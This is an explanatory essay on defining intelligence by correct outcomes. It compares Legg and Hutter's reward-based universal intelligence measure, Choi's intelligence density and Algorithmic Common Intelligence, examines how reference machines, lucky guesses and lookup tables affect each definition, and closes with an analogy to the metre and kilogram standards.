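# Defining intelligence by correct outcomes, and what makes beliefs and actions correct

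## The claim that intelligence is a tendency toward correct outcomes

Researchers in psychology, philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed dozens of definitions of intelligence without agreeing on one. One family of definitions treats intelligence as a tendency toward correct outcomes, so a system is intelligent to the extent that it tends to get things right. Choi (2026) similarly writes in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* that "intelligence is what gets tasks done correctly", and Barack and Jaegle (2022) describe intelligence in *Extended Intelligence* as "the disposition to perform tasks successfully".

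This definition is easy to accept but hard to apply, because it doesn't specify which outcomes are correct. The sum of 7,823 and 4,567 is 12,390 no matter who adds them, but whether a dinner, a career or a war turned out correctly seems to depend on who is judging. Philosophers and AI researchers have suggested several standards of correctness, and the choice among them affects what it means to call one system more intelligent than another.

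### Tendency, outcome, correct

A single lucky success, such as guessing the right answer to an exam question in chemistry without ever having studied it, does not show a tendency toward correct outcomes. Philosophers would call this tendency a disposition, a property that consists in what a thing would do under suitable conditions. A fragile glass is disposed to break when struck, even if nothing ever strikes it. Barack and Jaegle argue that intelligence is a disposition, since calling a student good at mathematics implies that she could solve problems she has never seen. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), which reviews definitions of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with broad competence), likewise finds that researchers give little weight to "a single impressive demonstration".

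The disposition comes in degrees, though some things lack it entirely. On Barack and Jaegle's account, someone who makes bad pancakes still has some disposition to make pancakes, whereas a rock on a tennis court is not playing tennis badly, since it has no potential to play at all. They also insist that the disposition depends on circumstances. A battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb together, but none of them can do it alone. Intelligence, they say, similarly belongs to an agent together with its context, including its tools and the people around it. A statement of a tendency does have to include the conditions under which it holds. Whether the tendency belongs to the agent or to the agent plus its surroundings is a separate question, and most of the literature attributes it to the agent.

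"Outcome" means what actually results, including through luck, as opposed to the method that led there. A doctor can prescribe the best available drug and lose the patient, while a quack prescribes a useless treatment and the patient recovers. The definition needs the word "tendency" because luck mostly cancels out over enough cases. On a broad reading, a belief can also be an outcome, since it is the result of thinking.

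Choi defines intelligence by correct results but also considers how they are produced. He compares a lookup table, which stores an answer to each question, with a short program that works the answers out. Over a fixed list of sums the two may agree perfectly, but Choi counts only the program as knowing arithmetic, because its length stays the same while the range of sums it can do grows without limit. Much of this difference shows up in outcomes, since the table can't answer a sum it doesn't contain, but some of it doesn't. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a table with a stored reply for every possible conversation up to some length. Its replies could be faultless, yet Choi's measure would still give it practically zero intelligence, because the measure divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs by the length of the system's full description. The disagreement between this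 measure and one based on outcomes alone is only one of principle here, because even for conversations of 100 words the table would need about 10^400 entries, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

An outcome is correct only relative to a standard, and the bare definition doesn't supply one. Choi restricts the argument to domains "where correctness is specifiable", which include arithmetic but exclude much of life. The correct action can also differ from what a person would do. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) contrasts the ideal in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's work on AI, a system that can "do the right thing", with Alan Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass for an ordinary human being. These standards can conflict, because ordinary people make mistakes and an interrogator would soon spot a machine that never made an arithmetic error.

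### Agents, beliefs and goals

An agent is anything that takes in information and acts, and that an observer can usefully describe as pursuing a goal, meaning something it is trying to bring about. The definition includes the observer because a great many objects take something in and respond to it. In *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), proposes that a system achieves goals if it is more useful to understand it by its outcomes than by its mechanisms. Someone living in a house can usefully think of the thermostat as trying to keep the room warm, but a handyman fixing it needs to think about its mechanism. If Sutton is right, whether something has a goal depends partly on who is observing it and why.

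A belief is how an agent takes the world to be. It need not be put into words, and it can come in degrees. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give the example of looking out of a window while expecting a blue sky, allowing for a grey one and ruling out a black one. In an online supplement to the book, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they divide the work of intelligence into prediction, which is having accurate beliefs about what will happen, and steering, which is bringing about the outcomes the agent is after.

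### The appeal of judging by results

A definition by results applies to anything that produces results, whatever it is made of. Yudkowsky and Soares compare intelligence with engines. A rocket engine, an electric motor and the muscles of a hamster on a wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but they are all engines because they turn some other form of energy into motion. Barack and Jaegle similarly deny that intelligence is a mechanism, because two people can have quite different brains without differing in intelligence, and an animal or an artificial network might match a person at a particular task. Definitions based on parts also risk being circular. Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, points out that if a system counts as intelligent because it uses AI methods, those methods count as AI methods because people designed them to produce intelligent behaviour.

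People also already know how to grade results, as they do in exams and games. AI developers do the same with benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks they use to track progress. *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence* (2023) borrows black-box testing from engineering. The tester supplies inputs and checks whether the outputs meet expectations, for instance on correctness and response time, without looking inside the system. Molina sees the same advantage, an objective method that avoids poorly understood questions about the mind, but notes that the measure of success depends on the task. A self-driving car can score well on journey time and badly on safety, comfort, fuel or tolls. One can combine many scores into a single index, but someone has to choose the tasks and the weights, and there is no agreement on how.

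The definition covers believing as well as acting. Yudkowsky and Soares give the examples of the stock market, which predicts short-term share prices better than nearly any individual, and the chess program Stockfish, which steers chess games toward checkmate better than any human. Neither can do much of what the other does. Chen's *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) reviews six families of definition, from IQ testing to learning efficiency, and arrives at a similar pair of abilities, predicting accurately and benefiting from the predictions.

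Chen takes his criteria for a good definition from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought that a proposed definition is more or less satisfactory rather than true or false, depending on how close it stays to ordinary usage, how exact it is, how fruitful it is for science, and how simple it is. Defining intelligence as speed over 100 metres would be exact but useless, because nobody means that by the word. "A tendency toward correct outcomes" is simple and close to what people mean, but it is inexact until someone specifies "correct".

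### Goals and correctness in published definitions

Most AI researchers who have defined intelligence have defined it in terms of goals. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers 70-odd definitions, eighteen of them from AI researchers. Nine of the eighteen use the word "goal", and a tenth, from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, refers to "the ends of the system". John McCarthy's definition is typical: "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The psychologists' definitions put more emphasis on learning, adaptation and abstract thought. Legg and Hutter summarize intelligence as measuring "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an environment is whatever the agent has to deal with. They went on to turn this summary into a mathematical measure.

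Samoili, López Cobo and colleagues (2020) had a similar result in a later survey for the European Commission, *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence*. They studied 55 policy, research and market documents from 1955 to 2019 and found four recurring features: perceiving the environment, processing information, making decisions, and achieving "pre-defined goals". Because these goals are "pre-defined", they may belong to the designer or the customer rather than to the system.

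Some systems are harder to describe in terms of goals than others. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) objects that image and video generators often have no clearly marked agent or environment, which makes it awkward to ask what goal they achieve. We can still ask whether the images or videos they generate are correct.

A few definitions explicitly mention correct or proper behaviour. Hideyuki Nakashima, in Legg and Hutter's collection, defines intelligence as the ability "to process information properly in a complex environment", and warns that the criteria of properness are not available beforehand. Greer (2026), in *A Discussion to Qualify Intelligence*, takes the idea furthest, saying that an entity has intelligence if it "behaves correctly, inside of the model for which it is defined". The model is roughly what kind of thing the entity is and how that kind of thing should behave.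 An if-then-else statement, which makes a program do one thing or another depending on a condition, is intelligent on this view if it chooses as it should. A rock thrown into a lake behaves correctly by sinking. Floating would be unintelligent for a rock, but if the rock turned out to be pumice, the observer would have had the wrong model.

Greer partly accepts this strange result, allowing rocks "very small levels of intelligence". But his final definition also requires awareness of success and failure, minimal effort and the ability to adapt after failing, and for higher intelligence he requires consistency, to exclude random acts. Barack and Jaegle would exclude the rock because it has no potential to perform a task. The more specific problem seems to be the standard of correctness. When that standard is "whatever things of this kind do", correct behaviour comes close to meaning expected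 behaviour, and almost everything achieves it.

### One pizza, two verdicts

Goals give a more demanding standard, but judging an outcome by them requires knowing what the person wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Alice, who likes pepperoni and hates pineapple, and Bob, who likes pineapple and dislikes pepperoni. If each ends up with a pineapple pizza, that is a sign that Alice made a mistake somewhere and that Bob steered well. The pizzas may be identical, so an observer who knows everything about them but nothing about Alice and Bob cannot tell which of the two did better.

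A utility function represents such preferences by giving each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Alice's might give 10 to pepperoni, 6 to plain cheese and 0 to pineapple, and Bob's might swap the 10 and the 0. The numbers represent how outcomes trade off as well as their order. If Alice can have either a plain pizza or a coin toss between pepperoni and pineapple, the toss has an average utility of 5, so by her own preferences she should take the plain pizza. Since pineapple gets 0 on her function and 10 on Bob's, which outcome is "correct" depends on whose function is used.

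Beliefs don't appear to split in the same way. If the closed box contains pineapple, Alice and Bob are both wrong to think it contains pepperoni, whatever they were hoping for.

The worry is older than AI. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading psychologists what intelligence is. Lewis Terman, in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, passed on Ernst Meumann's complaint that William Stern's definition, "general adaptability to the new problems and conditions of life", gave no clue for judging the value of different kinds of adaptation. The complaint about the pizza is the same, with "outcomes" in place of "adaptation".

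### What makes an outcome correct, and how anyone can tell

People who disagree about whether an outcome is correct may be answering different questions: what the word "correct" means, what makes this outcome correct, or how anyone can find out. In the earlier addition example, calling 12,390 the correct answer means that it matches the standard for the problem, which is the true sum. A fact of arithmetic makes it correct, and a teacher finds out by looking at the answer key. If a misprint in the key gives 12,930, the teacher will mark 12,390 wrong even though it is correct.

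Explaining what makes something correct is called grounding it, and the misprint shows why grounding is different from checking. In Alice's case, her preferences make the pineapple pizza a mistake, but a friend can only check by looking at her face, and may misread it. Some definitions treat grounding and checking as the same. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. Taken literally, this means no intelligence test could be inaccurate, since whatever it rewards is intelligence by definition.

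Going by the published definitions, the standard could come from the world, the agent's own goal or an outside judge, though few of their authors put it in those terms. Thorndike, in the same 1921 symposium, used the world as the standard when he defined intellect as the ability to respond well, judged by "truth or fact". The psychologist Robert Sternberg, in Legg and Hutter's collection, uses the agent's goal. He defines intelligence as skill in achieving "whatever it is you want to attain", within one's social and cultural setting, so a basketball player and a straight-A student can each succeed on their own terms. An outside judge is a person, group or procedure whose verdict counts. The judge is a culture in Howard Gardner's definition, which calls for solving problems or creating products "that are valued within one or more cultural settings", and a test in Boring's. The judge's standard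 might even be a single object that everyone agrees to compare things with, as a metal bar in France once fixed the length of the metre.

All three can turn up in one case, such as Molina's self-driving car taking a passenger to a destination. The actual roads determine whether the car has the road layout right. The car's goal determines whether stopping at the airport is a success, and that goal came from the passenger, who may also judge the trip. If the passenger said "airport" but meant a different airport from the one the car drove to, it is unclear whether the trip had a correct outcome, even if the car's map and driving were faultless.

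## Formal definitions of intelligence and the standard of correctness each assumes

A formal definition turns "a tendency toward correct outcomes" into a quantity, so it must specify what makes an outcome correct. The best-known definition uses a reward signal that the agent receives from its surroundings. Two newer proposals don't use rewards. Choi counts the different outputs a system can produce, and a theory called Algorithmic Common Intelligence bases its standard of correctness on examples of past behaviour.

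### Legg and Hutter: reward from the environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) bases its measure of intelligence on reinforcement learning. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one example, someone tosses two coins, and a player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the money is the reward. If the coins are fair, the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If they are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess.

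The agent's score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, and E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for most of the score.

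Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure, because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. They rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation.

Legg and Hutter could not give every environment the same weight, because there are infinitely many. They gave simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. The obvious continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. Examiners who mark 10 as correct and 58 as wrong are preferring the simpler rule.

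The standard of correctness in this measure is mainly the reward. Every agent has the same goal, to collect as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what earns it. Some environments in the sum reward pineapple pizza and others reward pepperoni, and an agent needs to do well in both kinds. The formula doesn't include the agent's own preferences, so it makes no difference which pizza Alice or Bob would have ordered. Legg and Hutter chose this design because a tester can't explain a goal in words to a dog, or to most machines, but can train a dog with treats.

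They concede that the universe contains no reward signal for particular agents. In humans, something like reward arises internally, as when a hot stove causes pain. But an agent with complete control over its own rewards could give itself the maximum, which would make the measure meaningless. They write that a more accurate model would have a separate "goal system" that observes the state of the world and assigns rewards, but for convenience they treat it as part of the environment. Whoever designs the goal system therefore decides what counts as correct, and the theory puts almost no limits on that decision.

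### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

Program length depends on the programming language, so K depends on the reference machine, which is the universal computer (one able to run any program) on which K is measured. Changing the reference machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent.

Suppose there are only two environments, with K = 3 for environment 1 and K = 5 for environment 2. An agent that always chooses action A earns a total reward of 1 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2, while an agent that always chooses B earns 0 in environment 1 and 1 in environment 2. "Always A" then scores 2⁻³, or 1/8, and "always B" scores 2⁻⁵, or 1/32. On a second machine, environment 1 might take 5 bits to describe and environment 2 only 3, which would swap the two scores even though the agents and environments are the same.

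An agent that could tell the environments apart, perhaps because one begins with a red light and the other with a green one, would score 5/32 on either machine. Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

The invariance theorem gave them some reason for optimism. Any universal machine can run another's programs with a translator, so the two machines' measurements of complexity never differ by more than the translator's length. But the weights depend exponentially on complexity, so a 2-bit translator allows the fourfold changes in the example, and a 100-bit translator allows changes by a factor of about 10³⁰. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) has a similar result for prediction, where changing the machine preserves the form of the guarantees but may make their constants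 large.

Prediction is still easier than choosing actions. A predictor sees what comes next whether or not its guess was right, so a bad starting assumption causes only a limited number of errors. An agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, so a bad enough assumption can stop it from ever collecting evidence against that assumption.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, used this difference to show how much the score can change. They studied AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which maximises expected reward under the same kind of weighting and so gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. (No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K in general.) They started with an arbitrary policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, and described an environment that behaves normally while the agent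 follows that policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. They then chose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that it gets nearly all the weight.

An AIXI built on that machine expects any departure from the policy of doing nothing to end in what Leike and Hutter call "hell". It does nothing as long as it expects doing nothing to earn more than some small reward, say 0.01. It never learns that it is wrong, because it cannot distinguish the trapped environment from the normal ones without departing from that policy.

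Judged on an ordinary machine, this AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. AIXI can also score badly if it is kept the same and the machine used to measure it is changed. On a machine that favours an environment where AIXI's first move leads to permanent minimum reward and every other first move leads to permanent maximum reward, AIXI scores almost 0, while agents that make a different first move score almost 1. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitably chosen machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the Legg-Hutter score is "entirely subjective". In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) reports a related result of his from 2009, that for any environment there is a reference machine on which every agent's score depends almost entirely on how it does in that environment.

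Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural. Requiring short translators to and from some ordinary machine would not exclude all of them. With a threshold of 0.01, the translator that lets the rigged machine run ordinary programs needs only 7 bits. The translator in the other direction has to include a description of the favoured policy, but that description is short for a policy such as "do nothing". Someone would also still have to choose the ordinary machine.

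### Attempts to pick a machine

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, respond by proposing symmetry as a property that a good reference machine should have. They allow negative rewards and pair each environment with a mirror image in which the sign of every reward is reversed. On a symmetric machine the two are equally complex. In the example with actions A and B, environment 1 and its mirror might both have K = 4, so "always A" would gain 1/16 in one and lose 1/16 in the other. Any agent that ignores its rewards scores exactly 0 on such a machine, so doing nothing can no longer get the highest score.

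However, requiring symmetry does not settle which machine to use. Alexander and Hutter's proof shows how to make any machine symmetric, by starting every program with a keyword for "normal" or "reversed". A machine biased toward chess would keep that bias after the change. They suggest that dependence on the machine might even be useful, since there are many kinds of intelligence, and one could measure chess intelligence by choosing a machine on which chess environments are easy to program. If they are right, we need to name a machine before we can say how intelligent an agent is.

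Other proposed properties have not been much more successful. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) compares the search to asking which features make a programming language good in itself, and finds that the answers are hard to pin down. Leike and Hutter recount that Markus Müller tried to rate machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the ratings never stabilize. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers what it calls a partial answer: if some class of machines is especially good for learning from data, its members cannot weight other machines arbitrarily.

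People could also agree on a machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests a "Schelling point", a choice people converge on because each expects the others to. Once they have agreed on a suitable machine, the exact choice matters little to the paper's results. Those results concern prediction, however, where invariance already helps. For agents that act, agreement would give everyone the same scores, but it wouldn't show that the scores measured anything worth caring about, because people could agree on a bad machine.

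Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, gives up on neutrality and uses a large language model as the reference machine. His test asks for the continuation of a series. A "program" is a description in ordinary language, and it counts as simpler when the model finds its wording more probable and needs less computation to carry it out. "The kings and queens of England" is therefore a simple program, whereas a bare computer would need every name spelled out. This deliberately ties simplicity to human culture. He gave the test to twelve language models, and they did worse on items with higher calculated difficulty (a rank correlation of −0.79). That is good evidence that the scale works for current AI systems, but weaker evidence that it would work for an agent with no human background, because all twelve models, like the reference model, learned from human writing.

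Hernández-Orallo also requires each answer to be "unquestionable", meaning that all explanations nearly as simple as the simplest one must agree on it. His original version of the test, from the 1990s, would reject the series a, b, b, c, c. The rule "the nth letter n times" gives c next, while "one a, then two of each later letter" gives d, and neither rule is clearly simpler. A series therefore has a correct next letter only if the simplest rules agree on it, and which rules are simplest depends on the machine used to measure simplicity.

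### Choi: counting outputs

Choi avoids rewards altogether. The intelligence density of a system S is

$$\mathcal{I}(S)=\frac{\log N(S)}{C(S)}$$

where N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one is no help in describing the other. C is the length of the system's full description, including its program and stored data but not the scratch paper it uses while working.

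A logic gate such as AND can output 0 or 1, so N = 2, and Choi puts its description at about 4 bits. Its density is therefore (log₂ 2)/4, or 0.25. A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is (log₂ 100)/700, or roughly 0.01. Extending the table to 10,000 entries lowers the density to about 0.0002, because the description grows in proportion to the number of entries while the logarithm grows much more slowly. The school method for long multiplication takes about 800 bits to describe, however long the numbers are. For numbers with n digits, its density is about 6.6n/800, which increases with n.

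On these figures, long multiplication overtakes the logic gate in density only at around 31 digits. Nobody would say that a gate is more intelligent than a method for multiplying 20-digit numbers, and Choi doesn't rely on the density at any one size. His test for knowing a domain (a field of inputs and outputs, such as arithmetic or chess) is whether the density grows without limit as the problems get bigger.

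Choi writes in the abstract that a system knows its domain if one finite mechanism can produce "correct outputs across an unbounded range of inputs", but later writes that the definition of density "makes no reference to correctness". The formula is consistent with the later statement. If the multiplication program had an extra instruction to add 1 to every answer, it would get every problem wrong. But it would have just as many independent outputs and its description would be only a few bits longer, so its density would barely change. Choi accepts this, and would call such a system a powerful but poorly calibrated generalizer rather than an unintelligent one.

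Choi needs correctness to exclude some odd cases, though it might otherwise be reasonable for density to measure capacity and a separate test to measure correctness. A source of truly random numbers technically meets his criterion for knowing, because it has a short description and an unlimited supply of independent outputs, and he appeals to correctness to say what it lacks. He also tries to bring correctness back in through "contextuality", which is high when an output is easy to predict from earlier outputs. But the program that always adds 1 also scores well on this measure, because its errors are perfectly regular, so contextuality detects consistency rather than correctness.

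The domain sets the standard of correctness. In ordinary arithmetic 1 + 1 is 2, but in arithmetic modulo 2, which has only the numbers 0 and 1, it is 0. Choi says that a diagnosis is correct relative to the patient's condition and a conversational reply relative to an evaluator's judgment. He thinks that fixing the domain also resolves Saul Kripke's puzzle about what determines which rule someone is following. But "the domain" covers quite different standards. The patient's condition is a fact that the doctor may have missed, whereas another evaluator might judge the same reply differently. The formula alone allows a system to have a high density without meeting either standard.

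### Algorithmic Common Intelligence: following precedent

Akira Pyinya's Algorithmic Common Intelligence (ACI), developed in a series of online posts, takes its standard from examples. An intelligent agent does the same thing in new situations as in past examples of doing the right thing. Pyinya's formula is

$$P(R\mid AB)=M(AB\mid A)$$

Here A is a record of examples of right behaviour, B is a possible continuation of the record, and R is the claim that B is the right thing to do. M is the prediction made by Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that predicts from every program that reproduces the record so far, giving shorter programs more weight. If only two programs reproduced the record, a 10-bit program that continued with B and a 12-bit program that continued with something else, the first would get four times the weight of the second, and the probability that B is right would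 be 4/5.

ACI is modelled on common law, where judges decide new cases by following earlier decisions. *A Brief Introduction to Algorithmic Common Intelligence, ACI . 1* calls the examples "precedents" and argues that any goal programmed into an AI captures only part of what they contain. A company might tell a delivery robot to be fast, but the company's past deliveries also show drivers slowing down near schools. Pyinya adds that an ACI agent wouldn't pursue a goal regardless of the consequences, because the consequences are part of the continuation B, and extreme behaviour would look nothing like the precedents.

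ACI also depends on the reference machine, because program length sets the weights. If the examples were a, b, b, c, c, the agent would have no clear precedent for its next letter.

The bigger problem is who decides which examples are correct. In law, a decision becomes a precedent because a court had the authority to make it, and a higher court can overrule it. The formula has no equivalent of a court and assumes that every example in its record is correct. For a program that learns to read handwriting, the people who labelled the training images decide what is correct. If they regularly mistook one kind of 7 for a 1, the program would learn to make the same mistake.

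Pyinya uses survival as the standard of correctness for living things. Every organism's ancestors lived long enough to reproduce, so what they did counts as right. But survival shows only that an organism's actions were right as a whole, since an animal can eat something poisonous, recover and have offspring. The standard also comes close to defining "right" as any action the organism survives.

The introduction to ACI describes past behaviour both as "the only evidence we know about human value" and as "the basis of all values". These claims differ on whether an example of past behaviour can be mistaken. It can be if the examples are evidence of something else that makes behaviour right, but not if they are themselves the basis. ACI is supposed to let an agent improve its goals by re-evaluating its precedents, which makes more sense if precedents can be wrong. A precedent might be wrong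 because it fits badly with the others, as lawyers sometimes argue, but then the standard would be coherence among the examples rather than the examples themselves.

### A lucky guesser

The three definitions lead to different judgments when someone gets a good result for a bad reason. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks about each one in turn, "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note, so by the thirteenth note a sensible player says yes every time. On that turn, however, the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A player not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern says no and survives. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the more intelligent answer, because it was more likely to succeed given what the player knew.

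Their measure gets this result by adding up scores across many environments. Suppose the harmless version of the game has a complexity of 10 bits, the deadly version has 20, and each note is worth 1/20. A player who always says yes earns 1 in the harmless game and 0.6 in the deadly one, where it collects twelve notes before the shot. A player who says no only to the thirteenth note earns 0.95 in both. After weighting by complexity, the second player's gain in the deadly game is about 1/150 of its loss in the harmless one. This result depends on the deadly game being more complex. On a reference machine that made the deadly game the simpler of the two, saying no to the thirteenth note could be the intelligent policy rather than a lucky one.

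A single environment can't separate luck from skill. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) proves that in any one environment without randomness, for any agent, another that ignores everything it observes can earn the same reward by making the same moves in the same order. Instead of adding up rewards, the paper treats environments as voters, each voting for the agent that does better in it. With infinitely many voters, there are reasonable ways to combine the votes without letting any one environment decide every outcome, but it is provably impossible to write down a concrete example of the mathematical object that such a rule requires. The voting rule also replaces the choice of weights with a choice of which sets of environments count as a winning majority.

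Choi's density is the same whether a guesser is lucky or unlucky, because the formula never compares the guesses with the answers. Luck is a bigger problem for ACI. If the survivors of the banknote game supply the examples, then saying no to the thirteenth note becomes a precedent. Pyinya welcomes this kind of survivorship bias as part of the theory, but it means that a lucky guess can become the right action after the fact.

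### A giant lookup table

Asked about Ned Block's table of stored replies, Legg and Hutter answer that they "simply do not care" how an agent works inside. If it succeeds across a huge range of environments, it is intelligent, however absurdly inefficient it may be. (Theories of bounded optimality, by contrast, judge an agent by what it could have done with limited computing power.)

Leike and Hutter show that a table could score very well on the measure. AIXI is incomputable, but a computable agent can store a finite number of its first moves in a table. Leike and Hutter's version of the measure gives later rewards less weight. If each step counts for 5% less than the one before, the steps after the first 100 carry about 0.6% of the total weight, so a table of AIXI's first 100 moves would score within 0.006 of AIXI. Even with only two possible observations per step, the table would need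 about 10³⁰ entries, and there is no general procedure for filling them in.

This table does no better than Block's on Choi's measure. ACI measures intelligence by behaviour, as Legg and Hutter do, but the table makes it harder to say what counts as a "new situation". The table's makers had already dealt with every situation when they filled it in, so they may be the ones who followed precedent.

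### A world that punishes clever agents

In an online exchange about Legg and Hutter's definition, one commenter objected that it makes intelligence good by definition. If three strategies would earn 10, −10 and 20 across all environments, the second is the least intelligent by this definition, even if it involves more sophisticated thinking than the first. That thinking might include one important consideration but omit another that would reverse its conclusion. The commenter wanted a definition that left open whether better thinking leads to better results, so that people could find out.

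The other participant agreed that a single world could penalise smart agents, but thought this mattered little over a broad range of worlds. He thought that if extra memory or computing power made an agent do worse overall, either the set of environments was very strange or the addition had damaged the agent's thinking. In the second case, he was willing to say that the agent had become less intelligent.

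This reply seems right about Legg and Hutter's measure, but it leaves out the ordinary idea that someone can be clever in a world that punishes cleverness. In their framework, an environment responds only to what an agent does. If it withholds reward from agents that solve a puzzle, agents earn reward there by leaving the puzzle unsolved. An agent that could learn this in time would deliberately stop solving puzzles. If the first solution is fatal, the agent has no chance to learn, and an agent that never attempts puzzles does better. If the reference machine gives that world enough weight, the agent that avoids puzzles gets the higher score. The formula contains no other notion of cleverness that would make this score unfair.

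The commenter's more realistic example was a person who becomes more trustworthy by proving that they aren't smart enough to cheat. It feels wrong to call this person the smarter one. Choi's definition doesn't force us to, since a system can have a high density and still get terrible results. On ACI, the right action depends on the agent's precedents. An agent whose precedents come from an ordinary world will go on solving puzzles, and will count as doing the right thing even while it is punished. One whose precedents come from survivors of the hostile world will have learned to avoid puzzles.

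### Why an even average produces a tie

If we drop the preference for simple environments and average over every possible way of assigning rewards, all agents get the same score.

An agent chooses once between actions A and B, and each action gives a reward of 0 or 1. There are four possible reward rules: neither action gives 1, only A does, only B does, or both do. "Always A" gets 1 under two of the four rules, and so does "always B", so both average 1/2.

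Learning doesn't help. With a second choice, the reward may depend on both actions, so a rule sets 2 rewards for the first step and 4 for the second, which gives 64 possible rules. Suppose that an agent tries A and gets a reward. Of the rules consistent with this, exactly half reward A the next time, and the same goes for B. Whatever the agent does, it averages 1/2 at each step across the rules, because for every rule under which the past would be a good guide, another rule gives the same rewards so far and then does the opposite.

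This tie requires more than pairing a world with its mirror image. Over ten rounds, "always A" scores 10 in a world where only A ever scores a point and 0 in the mirror image, where only B does, for an average of 5. An agent that starts with A and switches after a failure scores 10 and 9, for an average of 9.5. It does better because both worlds stay the same from one round to the next. Its average over all the rules, including those that change at every step, is also 5.

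Results of this kind are known as No Free Lunch theorems. Legg and Hutter correctly reply that these theorems don't apply to their measure, because it weights environments unevenly. Leike and Hutter found that a reference machine can still make all policies tie, at least for agents with a limited lifetime. Their machine adds random bits to each program, and these bits scramble the agent's actions before the environment responds. The agent's choices then make no difference, so every policy is optimal.

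A more modest standard rules out only agents that some rival matches in every environment and beats in at least one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) starts from this standard and calls choosing such an option "unintelligent". But across all computable environments, the test excludes no agent. Leike and Hutter proved that for any policy and any rival, there is an environment that treats both the same until their actions first differ, then gives the policy full reward forever and the rival nothing. Dominitz and Manski's test is useful only after the decision maker has limited the set of worlds it considers possible.

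Dominitz and Manski also reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and think that people differ enormously in what they call simple. This is a fair objection to treating the weights as facts about the world, but it doesn't justify the even average, under which experience is worthless. Experience would also be worthless in ACI if every continuation of the examples were equally likely, because no precedent would favour one action over another.

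## The comparison with units of measurement

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence depends on a reference machine, Choi's on a domain, and Algorithmic Common Intelligence (ACI) on a record of examples. Someone has to choose each of these, but that does not necessarily make intelligence a matter of opinion. People also had to choose how long a metre would be, and the length of a table is still a matter of fact. Perhaps defining "correct" likewise requires only a standard that people choose once and then apply to everything else.

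### How an object can fix a unit

In the eighteenth century almost every marketplace had its own weights and measures, which hindered long-distance trade and made cheating easier. French revolutionaries invented the metre to replace the local units of length. As Müller recounts in *The weight of Wittgenstein's standard metre* (2023), they avoided favouring any town by defining the metre as 1/40,000,000 of the Earth's circumference through the poles. Two expeditions in the 1790s measured the distance between Dunkirk and Barcelona, and craftsmen made a metal bar to match the result. From 1799 the bar itself was the standard.

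This bar was one metre from end to end, so people wore it down by touching the ends when they used it. Its replacement, which an international conference adopted in 1889, was slightly longer, and the metre was defined as the distance between two fine scratches on it at the temperature of melting ice. The international bureau responsible for the units, BIPM, describes the later changes in its *Historical perspective*. In 1960 a wavelength of light from krypton-86 replaced the bar, and since 1983 the definition has used the distance that light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second.

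The kilogram depended on an object for much longer. Until May 2019 it was the mass of one cylinder of platinum and iridium. NIST's *Kilogram*, from the US standards institute, explains that by definition the cylinder's mass was always exactly 1 kg, "even if it actually gained or lost mass". On rare occasions, measurement specialists compared the cylinder with its copies. Over a century, most of the official copies gained mass relative to it, by about 50 micrograms on average, or 50 parts in a billion. The copies might have picked up dirt from the air, or the cylinder might have lost material, and NIST thinks it most likely that both happened. If the cylinder alone had changed, the measured mass of an unchanged steel block would have gone from 1 kg to 1.00000005 kg.

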